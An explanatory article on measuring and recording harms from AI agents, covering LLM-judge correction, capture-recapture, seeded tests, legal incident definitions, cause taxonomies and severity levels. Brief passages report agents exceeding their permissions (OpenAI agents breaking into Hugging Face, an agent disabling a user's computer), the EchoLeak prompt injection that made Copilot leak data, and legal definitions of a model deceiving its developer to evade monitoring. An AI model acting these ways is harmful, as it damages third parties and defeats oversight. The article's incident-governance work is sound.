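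The reasons hospital staff miss harm are likely to apply to harm caused by AI agents too. A clerk who hears ten complaints about refunds every day may come to see a wrongful refusal as ordinary business, as hospital staff did with catheter infections. An engineer who looks for errors will ignore a harm that involved no error. The retailer can also use the same study design. It can take a random sample of customers, work out which of them the agent harmed, and only then look for those cases in its incident records.

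### Correcting an LLM judge's count

An LLM judge can read all 100,000 sessions, but the share it flags is not the share that is harmful. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it leaves alone. Its flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

*flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

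Rearranging this gives the true rate:

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. The algebra is the same for a judge that marks sessions as harmful.

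Suppose the judge flags 3% of the retailer's sessions, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate is then 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%. Of the 3,000 flagged sessions, roughly 1,030 are harmful and 1,970 are false alarms, and the judge has missed about 260 more harmful sessions. The raw 3% is more than twice the true rate. With these error rates, the flagged rate is higher than the true rate whenever fewer than about 9% of sessions are harmful.

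The judge's harm coverage is its sensitivity, which someone has to measure beforehand on sessions with known answers. The corrected total is more useful for assessing the retailer's other channels. If alerts and complaints together found 320 of the 1,280 harmful sessions, their coverage was 25%.

Everything depends on how well the retailer knows the two error rates. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 3% and changes one of them at a time:

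| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 1.3% | 1,280 |
| 70% | 98% | 1.5% | 1,470 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.1% | 1,140 |
| 80% | 97% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 99% | 2.5% | 2,530 |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity either reduces the estimated harm to zero or doubles it, because almost all the sessions are harmless and each point adds or removes nearly 1,000 false alarms. An error of ten points in the sensitivity changes the estimate by only a couple of hundred sessions.

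Lee and colleagues give a formula for the true rate's confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both error rates. If the retailer had measured those error rates on 500 harmless and 100 harmful sessions, the interval would run from 0% to about 2.7%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

In 2020, epidemiologists argued publicly about a Stanford study that tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for signs of past coronavirus infection. Of these, 50 people (1.5%) tested positive. But the team's range for the test's specificity went down to 98.1%, and at that value about 63 people would have tested positive even if nobody had ever been infected. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) warn that this kind of uncertainty can greatly affect estimates for a rare disease.

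The Stanford team's interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened it to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. The two statisticians concluded that the data were consistent with the high published estimates but also with an infection rate near zero, a conclusion repeated in Chance's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*.

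For a rare harm, the retailer may get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Suppose staff read 5,000 random sessions and find 64 harms. From that sample alone, the retailer can estimate that the true rate is between about 1.0% and 1.6%. If it instead used the same sessions to measure the judge's error rates and then corrected the judge's count, the range would be wider, about 0.8% to 1.8%. Lee and colleagues find conditions in which a corrected judge is more reliable than human labels alone, but this example does not meet them.

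The correction is attractive if the retailer can measure the judge once and reuse the result for months. Lee and colleagues show that such reuse is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He summarises a judge by *J*, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one judge had a *J* of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's.

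In that subject, reusing one set of error rates for both models made the less accurate model appear more accurate, with high apparent confidence. In simulations with a large enough gap in *J*, the correction gave worse results than the raw counts. A low *J* also makes the estimate less precise. The formula divides by *J*, so halving it roughly doubles the width of the range.

The retailer would have this problem whenever it updated its agent. Suppose the new version words its refusals differently, and the judge's specificity falls from 98% to 97% on the new version's sessions. If the true rate of harm stayed at 1.3%, the judge would flag 4% of sessions instead of 3%. An analyst who used the old error rates would wrongly report that the rate of harm had nearly doubled, to 2.5%.

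Fiedler favours a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

*estimate = harm rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in all sessions − flagged rate in the labelled sample)*

The number λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge, and is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the judge flags 3.4% of the 5,000 labelled sessions but only 3% of all sessions that month. The sample then probably has a slightly higher share of harmful sessions than the month as a whole, so with λ at 0.34 the estimate falls from 1.28% to about 1.14%. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased when the labelled sessions differ from those the company wants to measure. The retailer can avoid this by labelling a new random sample each month, but it then loses the saving that made the judge attractive.

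### Comparing alerts with complaints

A company can try to estimate the harm it misses by applying a method called capture–recapture to two detection channels. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists adapted the method to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from both of the registers they compare.

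Suppose monitoring finds 60 incidents in a quarter, complaints reveal 40, and 15 appear in both lists. Monitoring therefore found 15 of the 40 incidents that customers complained about, or 37.5%. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 60 are 37.5% of the total:

*total = found by monitoring × found by complaints ÷ found by both = 60 × 40 ÷ 15 = 160*

The two lists contain 85 different incidents, so about 75 are missing from both. This formula tends to give answers that are too high when the overlap is small, and Chapman's version corrects for that:

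*total = (60 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (15 + 1) − 1 ≈ 155*

The 95% interval around Chapman's estimate is about 105 to 205. The method takes little work because it uses records the retailer already has, but it assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and that the analyst matches the records correctly. If clerks left out the order number in some cases and the analyst recognised only 10 of the 15 matches, the simple estimate would rise from 160 to 240.

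Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because it requires that an incident found by monitoring be as likely as any other to produce a complaint. A double charge tends to appear in both lists because it sets off an alert and annoys the customer, while a polite but wrongful refusal tends to appear in neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low.

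The formula can underestimate the total by any amount. If, on top of the 160 incidents, there were 200 that no check covered and no customer noticed, the two lists would still contain 60 and 40 incidents, with 15 on both. The formula would still give 160, when the real total was 360.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the retailer responds to its alerts quickly enough to refund 10 of the 15 customers before they complain. Complaints fall to 30 and the overlap to 5, so the simple estimate rises to 360 even though the number of incidents has not changed.

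The first kind of dependence will probably be stronger for harms that customers may not notice, so the retailer can treat the estimate as a rough minimum. An estimate of 155 would be a good reason to look for at least 70 more incidents, but an estimate of 90 would be poor evidence that monitoring finds nearly everything.

A random audit is a much better second source than complaints, because staff are equally likely to read a session whether or not monitoring flagged it. The share of audited harms that monitoring also found is a direct estimate of coverage. Sampling flagged and unflagged sessions separately is more efficient, however, because at the rates in the first example, 1,400 sessions drawn from the whole month would contain only about 14 harms.

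### Planting known faults

A seeded test provides something the other methods lack, which is a harm whose existence the retailer knows about in advance. Staff might use dummy customer accounts to plant 20 wrongful refusals, 20 false promises and 10 disclosures of another customer's record in the live system. The calculation is simple:

*detection rate = seeded cases reported ÷ seeded cases planted*

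If monitoring reports all 20 refusals, 12 of the promises and all 10 disclosures, the retailer learns that its check on promises is weak. It also learns that the other two checks were working that day and that the alerts reached somebody. But a check that catches all 20 refusals could still miss up to 14% of such refusals.

A failed seeded test proves that monitoring can miss the seeded fault. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, 67 checks had been running an empty program. Its operators adopted a rule of deliberately breaking the system to confirm that each safeguard fires. Wu compares this with chaos engineering, in which engineers cause failures on purpose to see whether a service survives them, but here the test is whether the alarms work.

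The test has to run on the live system or an exact copy. Wu's development computer tolerated errors that the Mac running the assistant did not, and one fix tested only in development was released broken twice in a day. On the Mac, text with malformed characters crashed a monitoring script, which stayed down for 7 days. A seeded test on the development computer would have passed throughout. The retailer should follow each planted case from the conversation to the employee who is supposed to act on it, and record how long that takes. It also has to remove the planted cases from its statistics afterwards.

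Using planted cases to estimate total harm can give a figure that is too low. Monitoring reported 42 of the 50 planted cases, or 84%. If it also found 500 real harms, the estimated total would be 500 ÷ 0.84, or about 595, but the random audit's estimate was 990. The 84% partly reflects what the retailer chose to plant, and it would have been 60% if staff had planted only promises. More importantly, staff can plant only the faults they have thought of, and they are most likely to have written checks for those faults.

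Planted cases can also be easier to catch than real ones, as they were for Mohammadi's step-checking judge.

Wu provides some evidence that tests for known faults reveal little about unknown ones. Wu counted at least 28 silent failures over eight weeks, some of them within the same incident, but does not claim that the count is precise. The failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the number of safeguards grew, and each time they took a new form.

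### Why counts need a denominator

Even a good estimate of total harm can mislead a manager who compares one month with another. In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the system (which they call "exposure"), and how often a use causes harm.

The researchers' clearest example is self-driving cars. US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, and reports involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, and depends on Waymo's assumed share of all self-driving miles. The researchers considered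 two values for that share, and the one that implies fewer miles gives a 2025 rate of about 7.5, which is still below the 2024 rate.

A change in reporting can distort a count even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases for 2024, while the entries for 2025 implied between about 10,000 and 110,000. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's published estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed chatbot characters on several platforms. The researchers themselves estimated, mainly from OpenAI's figures and usage data, that such conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while the number of conversations in which they could occur tripled.

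They suggest choosing a denominator by phrasing the question in a fixed form: among a given group with a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? The retailer might ask how many of the customers who request a refund each month are wrongly refused. Exposure is then the number of refund requests.

The retailer also has to allow for changes in its own monitoring. Suppose it introduces the nightly comparison with the returns policy in December, and January brings the usual wave of returned presents:

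| | November | January |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful refusals detected | 20 | 90 |
| Harm coverage, estimated by audit | 20% | 60% |
| Estimated wrongful refusals | 100 | 150 |
| Detected refusals per 100 requests | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated refusals per 100 requests | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The number of detected refusals more than quadruples, and the detected rate nearly doubles even after dividing by exposure. But the agent now wrongly refuses a smaller share of customers, which the retailer can see only if it also divides by harm coverage. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because stable biases cancel out, but the bias is not stable when a company has just improved its monitoring.

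The total amount of harm can also rise while the rate falls. The agent wrongly refused about 50 more customers in January than in November, even though the rate was lower. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and warn that anyone using the label should also look at the absolute numbers.

The two coverage figures come from audits and are also uncertain. If coverage could have been anywhere from 12% to 33% in November and from 45% to 75% in January, the rate of wrongful refusals was between 1.5 and 4.2 per 100 requests in November and between 1.2 and 2.0 in January. These ranges overlap, so the improvement is likely but not certain. When the data cannot distinguish two periods, Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "unclassifiable" and treat that as a finding. An unclassifiable trend would give the retailer a reason to read more unflagged sessions before reporting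 that the agent had become safer.

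## What counts as an incident, and what should be recorded about it?

The number of incidents an organisation records depends on how it defines an incident. Suppose the retailer learns that its agent refused the coat refund, told another customer the wrong return deadline without costing her anything, and gave a thief a customer's home address. The retailer would record one incident if it counted only lost money, two if it counted every kind of harm, and three if it also counted near misses.

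### What the main definitions include

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. One of the broadest comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of cases, which counts alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment as an incident if an AI system is involved. Including alleged harm would let the retailer's staff open a record as soon as a customer complains, before anyone has confirmed what happened.

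The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires harm that has actually occurred. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

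The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard, so the wrong deadline would be a hazard, not an incident. The coat refusal qualifies as an incident only if losing $80 counts as harm to property, because the list doesn't mention consumers' financial losses.

The EU's AI Act defines a narrower term, "serious incident", which excludes near misses. It covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

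California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
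- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

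New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. An earlier version would have required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

No authority has ruled on the retailer's three events, but the definitions suggest these results:

| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
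| Wrongly refused refund of $80 | Incident | Incident, if lost money is harm to property | Not serious enough | Not an incident |
| Wrong deadline, no loss | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not an incident | Not an incident |
| Home address given to a thief | Incident | Probably an incident | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | Not an incident |

For its own records, the retailer should use a broad definition that includes near misses, because it can't later count events that nobody recorded, and it can still leave recorded events out of a count. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that no widely adopted system does this for AI. The definition still needs a limit, or staff would have to record every clumsy sentence the agent writes. The retailer could require that an event could credibly have harmed someone, for example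 by causing a customer who believed the agent to miss a deadline.

### Which reporting duties apply in December 2026

These laws put their duties mainly on the companies that develop AI:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
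| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | See below |

Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California, members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

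California counts the reporting deadline from the day the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer in New York therefore cannot gain time by putting off the decision. Its records have to show when staff first knew the important facts as well as when they declared an incident.

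The EU's AI Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, was postponed to the same date for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until Article 6 applies, Article 73's deadlines for reporting serious incidents appear to cover no systems. Companies that develop general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but shops that use those models do not.

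The retailer has none of these duties. It hasn't trained a frontier model, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business a covered developer. The retailer's agent probably won't be high-risk under EU law in December 2027 either. The EU's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and handling coat refunds doesn't fit any of these.

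### A large loss can fail every legal test

Suppose the agent sends refunds to the wrong accounts and customers lose $2 million. A sensible retailer would treat this as an emergency, but the loss is one five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold in the two states' definition of catastrophic risk. The agent also hasn't helped with a weapon, escaped anyone's control or committed anything like a crime. Even if a lawyer argued that the loss was serious harm to property under the EU definition, Article 73 would not require the retailer to report it.

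If a frontier model deceives its developer in the way California describes, the deception must be reported even if nobody has lost money.

Legal status therefore needs a separate field from severity. If staff could mark an incident as serious only when a law required a report, the $2 million loss would be recorded as minor. The legal field should record each law someone checked, the decision, who made it, and any deadline. It should also cover laws that aren't specific to AI, because the RAISE Act adds to a company's duties under other laws. The retailer might owe a report under privacy law for the disclosed address, or repayments under consumer law for the refused refunds.

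### Does an event during testing count?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Such an event should be recorded as an incident and not only as a test result, even though no customer was using the agents, because a break-in affects a separate company in the same way whether or not it happens during a test.

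Lawyers disagree about what the EU's AI Act required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to file its report. The definition of a serious incident contains no exception for tests, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers them.

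California's law has a narrow exception for testing, which applies only when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A hacking test is not obviously designed to bring out deception. The law also covers incidents involving models that the public cannot use yet, since the state's form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. Even so, a developer would have to report an event like the break-in only if it met one of the law's four descriptions.

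For its own records, the retailer can use the simpler rule of asking whether the effects reached anyone outside the test. Suppose staff try out a new version of the agent on dummy accounts, but someone has connected its tools to the live order system. If the agent cancels 12 real orders, that is an incident. If it tries to cancel them and a permission check stops it, that is a near miss. If it cancels 12 dummy orders, that is a test result, and staff have something to fix before release. A seeded test isn't an incident either, unless the planted fault reaches a real customer.

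### Questions that a single label mixes together

A company's incident form may have one field called "type", with options such as "search error", "lost refund", "data breach", "critical" and "reportable". The coat refusal fits at least the first two. If employees file 35 wrongful refusals under "lost refund" and 25 under "search error", a manager who looks up lost refunds will find only 35 of the 60.

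The options overlap because they describe different aspects of an incident. "Search error" is a cause, "lost refund" is a harm, "critical" is a severity level and "reportable" is a legal status. "Data breach" describes what happened and suggests whom it might have harmed. The form should have separate fields for what the agent did, whom it harmed and how, what caused the incident, how severe it was, and whether the company has to report it.

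Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that conflicting definitions cause trouble because legal duties depend on them, but that several classification schemes, or taxonomies, can work side by side if each answers a different question. The AIID uses more than one taxonomy, although nobody has yet applied any of them to the whole database.

To classify harm, the retailer could use the AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and sorts harms into categories such as physical health or safety, financial loss and human-rights violations.

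The coat refusal is a tangible financial loss that has occurred. The disclosed address needs one entry for the loss of privacy, which is intangible and has occurred, and another for a burglary or assault that may follow, which would be tangible. If the form allowed only one entry, a clerk who chose "privacy" would leave no record that the customer might be in danger.

The form also has to cover people who never used the agent. The customer whose address the agent gave away was not in the session, because the thief was impersonating her. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template focuses narrowly on affected users. Their own template has separate counts for users and non-users.

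### Classifying the cause

The AIID hosts a taxonomy of causes called Goals, Methods and Failures. It records what the AI system was for, which technology it used and what technical failure led to the bad behaviour, and it marks each answer as "known" or "potential". In the coat incident, the goal was to answer refund requests, the method was a language model with a search tool, and the failure was a search that missed a policy page. The failure is "known" because the employee who opened the trace could see which pages the search had returned. Any explanation of why the search missed the page is "potential" until an engineer has tested it.

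A list of technologies goes out of date. Sidhu and colleagues observe that if a list had been written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". A list of specific products would have the same problem, so the retailer should keep its categories general and record the exact version elsewhere.

Ezell and colleagues propose a scheme designed for agents, with three kinds of cause that can all contribute to one incident. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, though the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

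Cognitive errors have four subtypes, and a trace can often tell them apart when the customer sees the same result. The agent could have failed to pay for the coat in any of these ways:

- Observation: the search returned the extended policy, but the agent did not use it.
- Understanding: the agent used the page but took it to cover only purchases made in December.
- Decision-making: the agent interpreted the page correctly but gave priority to an instruction to keep refunds low.
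- Action execution: the agent approved the refund but sent the wrong order number to the refund tool.

In the actual session, the search never returned the page, so the main cause was contextual. A system factor may also have contributed, if the agent's standing instructions did not tell it to check for seasonal exceptions. The agent also drew a conclusion from too little information, which Ezell and colleagues class as an error of understanding. Each cause suggests a different repair. If the form allowed only one cause, the retailer might fix the search but not the instructions, and the agent could make the same mistake the next time a page went missing.

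### What to keep about the session

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what belongs in an incident report and what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report can circulate widely, so it should leave out most personal data:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| **Session** | The relevant parts of the log, without personal details | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised identifiers |
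| **Agent** | Exact versions of the model and system, and settings such as the random seed | Records of changes to the model and software, evaluation results and safety measures |
| **Tools** | Each tool's name and version, what it can do and what data it can reach | Every attempted call, the result, any error, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Staff can easily overlook the state of a tool. If an engineer repairs the policy search on 12 January and an investigator repeats the coat customer's question on the 13th, the agent will give the right answer. The investigator might then conclude that the customer misunderstood the original answer. The retailer can avoid this by saving the list of pages the search covered when the customer asked. The model version matters too, because the supplier may have replaced the model since.

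The log may also contain the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a false assumption, such as "returns close after 30 days". But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so investigators should check it against the tool calls.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can use a customer's account to make purchases. For the retailer, opening an incident record should automatically stop deletion of the sessions it refers to. Otherwise the evidence could reach a 30-day limit and be deleted while staff are still discussing the cause.

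### How long it lasted and who noticed

A record needs at least three dates. The template from Sidhu and colleagues has fields for when the incident started, when somebody detected it and when it ended, and for whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. The first two dates show how long the incident went undetected. The retailer should also record the detection channel, because if a complaint revealed the incident after a long delay, monitoring missed the harm for that whole time.

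The end date can be ambiguous. In the template it is the day the system returned to normal, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that someone filling in the Commission's form could take it to mean the day the harm stopped or the day the company remedied it. These dates can be weeks apart. A retailer that repaired its search on 12 January might close the incident while hundreds of customers are still waiting to be repaid, so it should record the dates of the repair and the last repayment separately.

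A record of the coat incident might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent refused refunds that the extended returns policy allowed |
| Start | 2 December (estimated) |
| Detection | 9 January (known), through a phone complaint, after 38 days of silence |
| Repair | 12 January (known) |
| Last repayment | 26 January (known) |
| Whom it harmed | About 270 customers (estimated) |
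| How | Tangible financial loss of about $21,600 (estimated) |
| Causes | Search missed the policy page (known); instructions did not mention seasonal policies (potential) |
| Severity level | Set under separate rules |
| Legal status | No report due under AI laws; legal team checking consumer law |
| Evidence | Session numbers, traces, agent version, list of searchable pages |

The start date is 2 December, the first day the fault could have harmed anyone, because an item bought on 1 November passed the 30-day limit that day. Staff can confirm the date by running the nightly comparison on old decision records. If they had used the date of the first complaint, the incident would appear to have lasted three days, and they would have looked for only a few of the 270 customers.

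Many of these entries will be wrong or empty on the first day. Sidhu and colleagues recommend linked initial, follow-up and final reports, so that nobody delays the initial report while looking for a precise number. The retailer should keep the earlier versions. If the estimate rose from 1 customer to 270, the record should show when staff learned this, particularly if a legal deadline depends on it.

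### Where one incident ends

Suppose the retailer promises to refund the $5 delivery fee when a parcel is late, but a fault makes the agent refuse this refund to 3,000 customers. Some of them phone, and each time a clerk pays the $5 from a small goodwill budget and closes the ticket. No single ticket would justify calling an engineer, but the 3,000 refusals clearly would if they were treated as one incident with a loss of $15,000.

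Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeated failures as an open problem, and it can also matter legally. California and New York set their thresholds for harm from "a single incident", but Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the AI laws they compared defines the word "incident" by itself. If a fault in a frontier model contributed to 60 serious injuries in 60 separate conversations, the threshold of 50 people might apply only if a court counted the injuries as one incident.

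A workable rule is to put two events in the same incident if one specific repair would have prevented both. Correcting the delivery-fee rule would have prevented all 3,000 refusals, so they belong together. The coat refusals need a different repair, so they form another incident, even though those customers also missed out on a refund. Similar harm does not make two events the same incident. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One involved another car's unexpected braking, and the other a misidentified stop sign. A form that recorded only a collision and an injury would make them look like the same problem.

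The cause is often unknown at first, so staff need a provisional rule too. They could group events in which the agent made the same decision about the same kind of request, then split or merge the groups once an engineer finds the fault. Each event should keep its own entry within the group.

Grouping can also hide things:

- A vague cause can absorb everything. If staff accept "the model made a mistake" as a common cause, one enormous incident stays open for years and new faults disappear into it. Requiring a specific repair prevents this.
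- A total can bury the worst case. If one of the 3,000 customers lost $5 and another also had her address disclosed, an average loss of $5 tells a manager nothing about the disclosure. The record should show the worst single event next to the total.
- Merging makes the figures look better. A manager can turn 3,000 incidents into one without helping anybody, so reports should give the number of people harmed as well as the number of incidents.
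- Splitting can avoid a threshold. If losses above $10,000 go to a director, someone could divide the $15,000 into three weekly incidents of $5,000.
- A new event can start a new legal deadline. If the latest event in an old group involves an injury, staff have to check its legal status again.

If the fault comes back after the repair, the retailer should open a new incident and link it to the old one. Reopening the old record would make it look as if the fault had lasted the whole time and hide that the repair had failed.

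Sometimes only the model's supplier can see all the related cases. If 40 shops use the same model and each sees a few odd refusals, each shop may have too few cases to notice a pattern. Ezell and colleagues want reports to give the exact model version partly so that investigators can combine cases like these.

### When people disagree about the cause

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent built on Claude to connect to his desktop computer over the network. He then walked away and forgot it was running. Ezell and colleagues recount that the agent made unintended changes to the system that left the computer unusable.

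These facts support three explanations: the agent did more than its user had asked, the user left it unsupervised, and the agent had permission to change the system when it only needed to connect. A vendor might prefer to call this user error, while a customer would probably blame the agent.

Investigators can check each proposed cause by asking whether the harm would still have happened without it. The agent would probably not have broken the computer if it had stopped after connecting, if Shlegeris had watched and stopped it, or if its account could not have changed system files. The record should therefore include all three causes. The retailer should also note who proposed each cause and what evidence supports it, because the employee filling in the form may be the one who set the agent's permissions.

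Evidence can also be too thin to settle the question. In 2025 researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private information. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Only Microsoft had the logs that might show which explanation was right. In the retailer's records, both explanations would stay "potential" until someone examined the logs.

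The description of what happened should not depend on the outcome of such a dispute. Under the template from Sidhu and colleagues, reporters describe what the system did and put causal explanations in a separate field. Both sides can accept "The agent changed system settings and the computer stopped working," but they would disagree about whether the agent malfunctioned.

Legal responsibility is also a separate question. The RAISE Act expressly leaves large developers free to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm. Companies have an interest in making that argument, so the retailer's definition of an incident should not depend on who was at fault. If the definition covered only the agent's errors, a manager could remove the 270 refused refunds from the count by blaming the search tool.

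## How should severity be set so that the response fits?

Staff at the retailer set the severity level in each incident record under separate written rules, which determine whether an engineer gets a phone call at night or a ticket to read next week. Most companies already have such rules for their software, and it is easiest to apply them to agents too. At the retailer, that could give a short outage the highest severity level and 300 wrongly refused refunds no level at all.

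### What ordinary severity levels assume

Software companies usually number their severity levels, with 1 as the worst. At Atlassian, which makes project management software, a SEV 1 incident is critical, such as a customer-facing service that is down for everyone. In a SEV 2, the service is down for some customers or a critical function has failed, and a SEV 3 is a glitch that causes slight inconvenience. SEV 1 and SEV 2 incidents alert on-call staff at any hour, while a SEV 3 can wait for the working day. *Severity Levels*, from the alerting software company PagerDuty, has five levels and encourages very specific definitions, usually with a percentage of users or accounts affected.

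These levels work well for outages because the company can see that the service is down and roughly how many people it affects, each of them suffers in much the same way, and most of the trouble ends when the service comes back. When an agent wrongly refuses customers, nobody knows how many it refused until someone searches for them, and repairing the policy search doesn't pay anyone back. Atlassian tells outside developers that it grades incidents mainly by the number of users or apps affected, and by which capabilities have failed when it doesn't know the number. In the coat incident, the retailer couldn't have used either measure at first, because it didn't know how many customers were affected and every capability was working.

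Atlassian's severity levels cover more than outages, since SEV 1 includes security breaches and the loss of customer data. But if an agent opens the wrong customer's record, with no attacker and no error, staff may not recognise this as a security breach.

### Measuring the harm

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades public incidents by harm. An LLM reads the reports of each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described the original version, which added measurable criteria to CSET's categories of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used an adapted version with these thresholds:

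| Level | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **1 Negligible** | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| **2 Minor** | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| **3 Substantial** | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| **4 Severe** | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| **5 Catastrophic** | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy |

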